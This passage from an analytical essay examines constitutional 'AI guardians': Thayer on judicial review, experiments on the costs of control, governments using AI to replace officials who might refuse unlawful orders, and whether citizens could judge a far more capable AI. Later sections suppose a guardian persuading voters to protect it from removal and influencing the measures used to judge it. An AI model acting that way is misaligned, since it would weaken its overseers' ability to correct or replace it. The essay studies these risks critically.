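A guardian that needs public support might also weaken it. James Bradley Thayer, a Harvard law professor, made a similar argument about courts in *John Marshall* (1901), his book about the former chief justice. He thought judges were striking down laws too readily, and that frequent use of this power tended to "dwarf the political capacity of the people".

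In his account, legislators who expect judges to correct them stop thinking carefully about the constitution and start to assume that whatever it allows is acceptable. Voters become careless about whom they elect and are glad when judges step in to correct the bad laws that result. The judges then have more and more to correct.

Thayer supported this with cases from the 1870s in which the Supreme Court had declined to interfere. It let states regulate the prices of grain warehouses and railways, and let Congress make people accept paper money. He admitted that different decisions might have saved the country some harm, but thought the country gained more from the political debates that followed. He had no comparison to support this. A researcher could look for one in countries that adopted constitutional review later, by checking whether their legislators argued less about the constitution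 afterwards.

Moyn and Stern (2025), in *To Save Democracy from Juristocracy*, trace Thayer's view to what they call "educative democracy", the theory that a mass electorate would make mistakes but learn from them better than any governing elite would. Thayer was in England in 1883 while Parliament debated a bill that nearly doubled the number of voters. Soon after he got home, the Supreme Court struck down the Civil Rights Act of 1875, which had banned racial discrimination in places such as inns and theatres.

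People learn less from a mistake when somebody else suffers for it. If a majority passes a law that harms a small minority, most voters may never notice the harm. Thayer's argument is therefore stronger for paper money, which affects everyone, than for the treatment of prisoners or religious minorities. But judges don't always side with the minority either, as the 1883 case shows.

An AI guardian could make the problem Thayer described worse. He pointed out that legislatures generally had no right to ask courts for advice, and that some constitutional questions never reached a court, so lawmakers had to decide for themselves. A guardian could check every draft bill within seconds, so a legislator could keep changing the wording until the bill passed the check, without considering why the constitutional limit existed.

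Thayer's remedy was for judges to strike down federal laws only when the laws were clearly unreasonable. Moyn and Stern argue that it failed because it relied on judges to restrain themselves, and judges too easily ignored the rule or claimed to follow it when they didn't. Designers could build the same rule into an AI guardian, which might apply it more consistently. But whoever set the threshold would decide how unreasonable a law had to be before the guardian struck it down.

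Quick enforcement could also leave voters knowing less about their leaders. If a guardian releases the broadcaster's money seconds after a minister blocks it, the broadcaster never misses a payment and the press may have no story. A year-long court case would have told voters much more about the minister. Leaders could also promise popular but unconstitutional policies, knowing the guardian would stop them, as in Stephenson and Fox's model of posturing.

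A guardian that was almost impossible to remove would also have less reason to pay attention to the public. Judges who fear disobedience hold hearings, explain difficult rulings and sometimes compromise. Such a guardian could protect unpopular people despite public anger, but that anger would do nothing to correct its mistakes. Its designers could still require hearings and explanations, though this would depend on their judgment instead of public pressure.

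### Does control reduce cooperation?

Some economists think controlling people can make them less willing to cooperate, an effect called crowding out. If a guardian forced officials to comply, their own reluctance to break the law (*n* in the simplified game) might shrink, and they might behave worse wherever the guardian had no control. A minister who had to pay the broadcaster this year might try harder to cut its budget next year.

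Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested crowding out in a laboratory game. One player, the agent, had 120 units of money and chose how many to give to another player, the principal, who received two units for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either require a minimum gift or set no minimum. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 units, depending on the version of the game.

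Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum of 5 or 10, and principals earned less on average by imposing one. With a minimum of 20, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Most agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

Whether a minimum raises or lowers the average gift depends on how many agents are generous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that generous agents give 25 units with no minimum and 18 with a minimum of 10, while selfish agents give nothing with no minimum and 10 with one. If four in five agents are generous, the minimum lowers the average gift from 20 to 16.4. If only half are generous, it raises the average from 12.5 to 14.

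Later researchers had trouble repeating the result. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) repeated the version with a minimum of 10 in a paper also titled *The Hidden Costs of Control*, whose subtitle calls it an unsuccessful replication. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, ran three repetitions with 364 students in Germany and Italy. Their results largely conflicted with the original, because the negative reactions to control were mostly small and rarely outweighed the benefit of stopping selfish agents from giving nothing.

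The published version, *Hidden costs of control* by Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), reported four repetitions with 476 participants. It largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but found that they were usually too small to make control backfire. This evidence supports some crowding out, but gives little reason to expect it to cancel the benefits of enforcement.

The researchers also ran the game with 228 people whose pay did not depend on their choices, and there the hidden costs did outweigh the benefits. People may therefore object to control more strongly when objecting doesn't lower their pay. Surveys and experiments about courts have the same weakness, so people who say they would resent an AI guardian might accept it more readily in practice.

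As Ploner and colleagues explain, the negative effect disappeared in one of the original treatments, where the experimenters imposed the minimum themselves and the principal had no choice. Agents seem to have resented another person's decision to control them more than the limit itself. Officials might similarly accept a guardian that had bound every government for decades, but resent one that their opponents had installed to restrain them.

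These experiments measured how people react to limits on themselves, so they don't show whether citizens who watch a machine restrain their government become less willing to defend the constitution.

### Whether reliable enforcement builds support

Reliable enforcement could also increase public support. In Carrubba's model, people come to value a court after they see governments obey it. A self-executing guardian could quickly build a record of compliance, since detainees would go free on time and agencies would pay what they owed. It might also decide far more cases than a court, so more people would have won a case.

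An AI guardian might not gain public support by succeeding. Support for South Africa's Constitutional Court grew little while the government was obeying it. If few people noticed that obedience, even fewer might notice an AI guardian's successes, because it could stop violations before anyone was harmed.

Support and political capacity could also move in opposite directions. In Thayer's account, voters are grateful to the judges but grow less able to govern themselves. Suppose *c* is 75 times the share of citizens who would act to defend the guardian. At first, 40 percent are loyal to it and half of those would act, so *c* is 75 × 0.20 = 15. After years of good service, 50 percent are loyal, but only a fifth of those would act because they are used to leaving such matters to the guardian. *c* then falls to 75 × 0.10 = 7.5.

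In the removal example with *r* at 20 and *s* at 0.9, the guardian would have survived at first but would now fall, even though surveys would show it had become more popular. To detect this, researchers would have to ask people what they would do if the government switched the guardian off, as well as whether they want to keep it.

### Replacing the officials who might refuse

The public can put pressure on a government by refusing to cooperate, as when Israeli reservists threatened not to serve. AI could weaken this pressure by doing the work of people who might refuse.

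In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that American presidents have never fully controlled the executive branch because nobody can supervise nearly three million employees. Officials can delay orders, misread them or quietly resist. Rozenshtein thinks AI could prevent much of this. A government could train a system on the president's speeches and decisions, then use it to check every memo and recommendation against his likely wishes.

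He notes that the Trump administration had already used an AI model to classify federal employees' replies to an email that asked them to accept new conditions or leave. The same methods could search their messages for signs of disloyalty. He also cites a military video analysis programme in which 20 people using AI did work that had required 2,000.

In the earlier example from Dragu and Polborn's model of reluctant administrators, a ruler settled for a legal policy that yielded 6.3 because administrators would put only half effort into an illegal one worth 10 at full effort. If software raised that effort above 63 percent, he would choose the illegal policy.

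Automation would also make a guardian easier to remove. Suppose 9 of the 15 points of public cost come from lost votes and 6 from lost cooperation. If the government no longer needs that cooperation, *c* falls to 9. With *r* at 20 and *s* at 0.9, the total cost of removal is 28.1, which is less than the gain of 30. This assumes *r* stays the same, but *r* might also fall if AI could replace the engineers who would have refused to switch the guardian off.

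A ruler who defied a court could still lose votes, but that threat also depends on officials. Voters can remove him only if somebody counts the votes honestly and he has to leave when he loses. If he could replace the people who run elections and enforce their results, voters' anger might matter much less.

But human officials are not always much of a safeguard. ICE violated many orders in Minnesota even though human officials and lawyers handled the cases, and the resignation of some of those lawyers did not stop the violations. If most officials would have gone along anyway, automation removes less protection than the argument suggests.

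Rozenshtein is also describing what AI could do, and his main example involves sorting emails, which is very different from carrying out illegal orders. He mentions the possibility of "law-following AI" designed to stay within constitutional limits. Such systems could refuse unlawful orders in every office at once, but developers would first have to teach them what following the law means, and a president could choose a more obedient system.

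### Could a guardian manufacture its own support?

An AI guardian might try to win public support by talking to people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments that included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the studies of political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again.

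The AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters. It beat the debaters by 4.6 points even though they had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it could provide. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters.

Most of the effect faded. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. In a separate experiment, people gave much more to charity when persuaded by the AI than by canvassers, but after about four and a half months there was no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

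Diffuse support is by definition lasting, so a single conversation looks like a poor way to create it. Loyalty to an institution may also be harder to shift than the policy opinions these experiments changed. Mondak's short message in defence of the Supreme Court did not make people more loyal to it. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but the study did not test whether their effects add up.

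However, a guardian might need only temporary support. If a government plans to remove the guardian next week, a 13-point shift in opinion could matter even if most of the shift disappears by the following year. But the guardian would have to reach enough people in time. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments volunteered for paid surveys and talked for a median of 14 minutes. Few voters may want to spend that long discussing the constitution with a machine.

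The government could use the same technology against the guardian, and it would probably control more ways to reach people. Rozenshtein imagines a president who responds to a scandal by flooding the internet with personalised messages, while news of court decisions gets buried. If such a campaign reduced *s* from 0.9 to 0.6, the government would remove a guardian with *r* at 20 and *c* at 15, because it would gain 30 and lose 29 by doing so.

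Even if both sides had equally persuasive systems, the companies that supply them could affect the result. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers can decide which positions their models will argue for. A developer that wanted to keep a government contract might make its model less likely to defend the guardian.

Persuasion would also make public support less useful as a check on the guardian. Participants had great difficulty telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally associated with changes in opinion. A guardian that could persuade people to support it might keep a high *c* after a series of bad rulings. Officials would still have reason to fear the public, but public support would no longer be good evidence that the guardian was doing its job.

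### Judging an authority more capable than its public

Even without persuasion, people may be unable to tell whether a very capable guardian is doing its job. Rost argues that theories of government assume rulers and citizens have roughly similar mental abilities, so citizens can understand the reasons they are given, compare results with promises and recognise abuses of power. He examines the case of an AI system that has limited legal authority but is far more capable than any human or human institution across a wide range of subjects.

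Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning they could not follow even if they saw it. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to use a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, although its developer kept the method secret. Disclosure could have solved that problem because the program was a fairly simple statistical model, but it would not help if a guardian's reasoning were beyond human understanding.

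Existing institutions are subject to several checks that can work independently. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still see whether it met its inflation target, question its leaders and eventually replace them. Rost argues that if the institution were a vastly more capable AI, these checks would all fail together, because each depends on people's ability to judge the AI's work for themselves.

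People might still judge an AI guardian by its record, as patients judge a doctor whose training they lack. Rost thinks this is the most promising basis for its legitimacy, but sees two difficulties. The AI's decisions would change the world in ways that make it hard to know what would have happened without them. The AI might also be able to influence the measures people use to judge it.

One could object that Rost's argument assumes its conclusion. He judges the AI by democratic standards that require citizens to understand and challenge authority, so an AI that nobody can understand is bound to fail. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results by the same standards. This shows that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a far more capable AI could ever pass. His better reply is that democratic theory relies on citizens and those in authority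 having similar abilities, and that this reliance is worth exposing.

The argument applies less to an ordinary guardian with a narrow job. A voter who could not have designed the German party finance formula can follow the arithmetic that shows it restored the old payment. Anyone can check whether a detainee has gone free. But whether a constitution forbids crosses in classrooms depends on a contested judgment, and no one can check the answer in a similar way.

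Most citizens don't follow the reasoning of human judges either, but they can rely on lawyers, journalists and opposition politicians who understand the rulings and will complain about bad ones. If Rost is right, these experts would be almost as unable as everyone else to judge a vastly more capable guardian.

A ruler could then say that the guardian had malfunctioned, and nobody could prove him wrong. His supporters would have little reason to punish him for removing it, so *c* would be low even if the guardian had worked perfectly. If it really had malfunctioned, people who trusted it might fight to keep it.

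Rost suggests limiting such a system to subjects where people can judge the results, and using several AI systems that check one another. If three independently built guardians agreed that an order was unlawful, a ruler would find it harder to blame a malfunction and would have to disable more than one system. Having three guardians would help much less if they had all learned from similar data and made the same mistakes.
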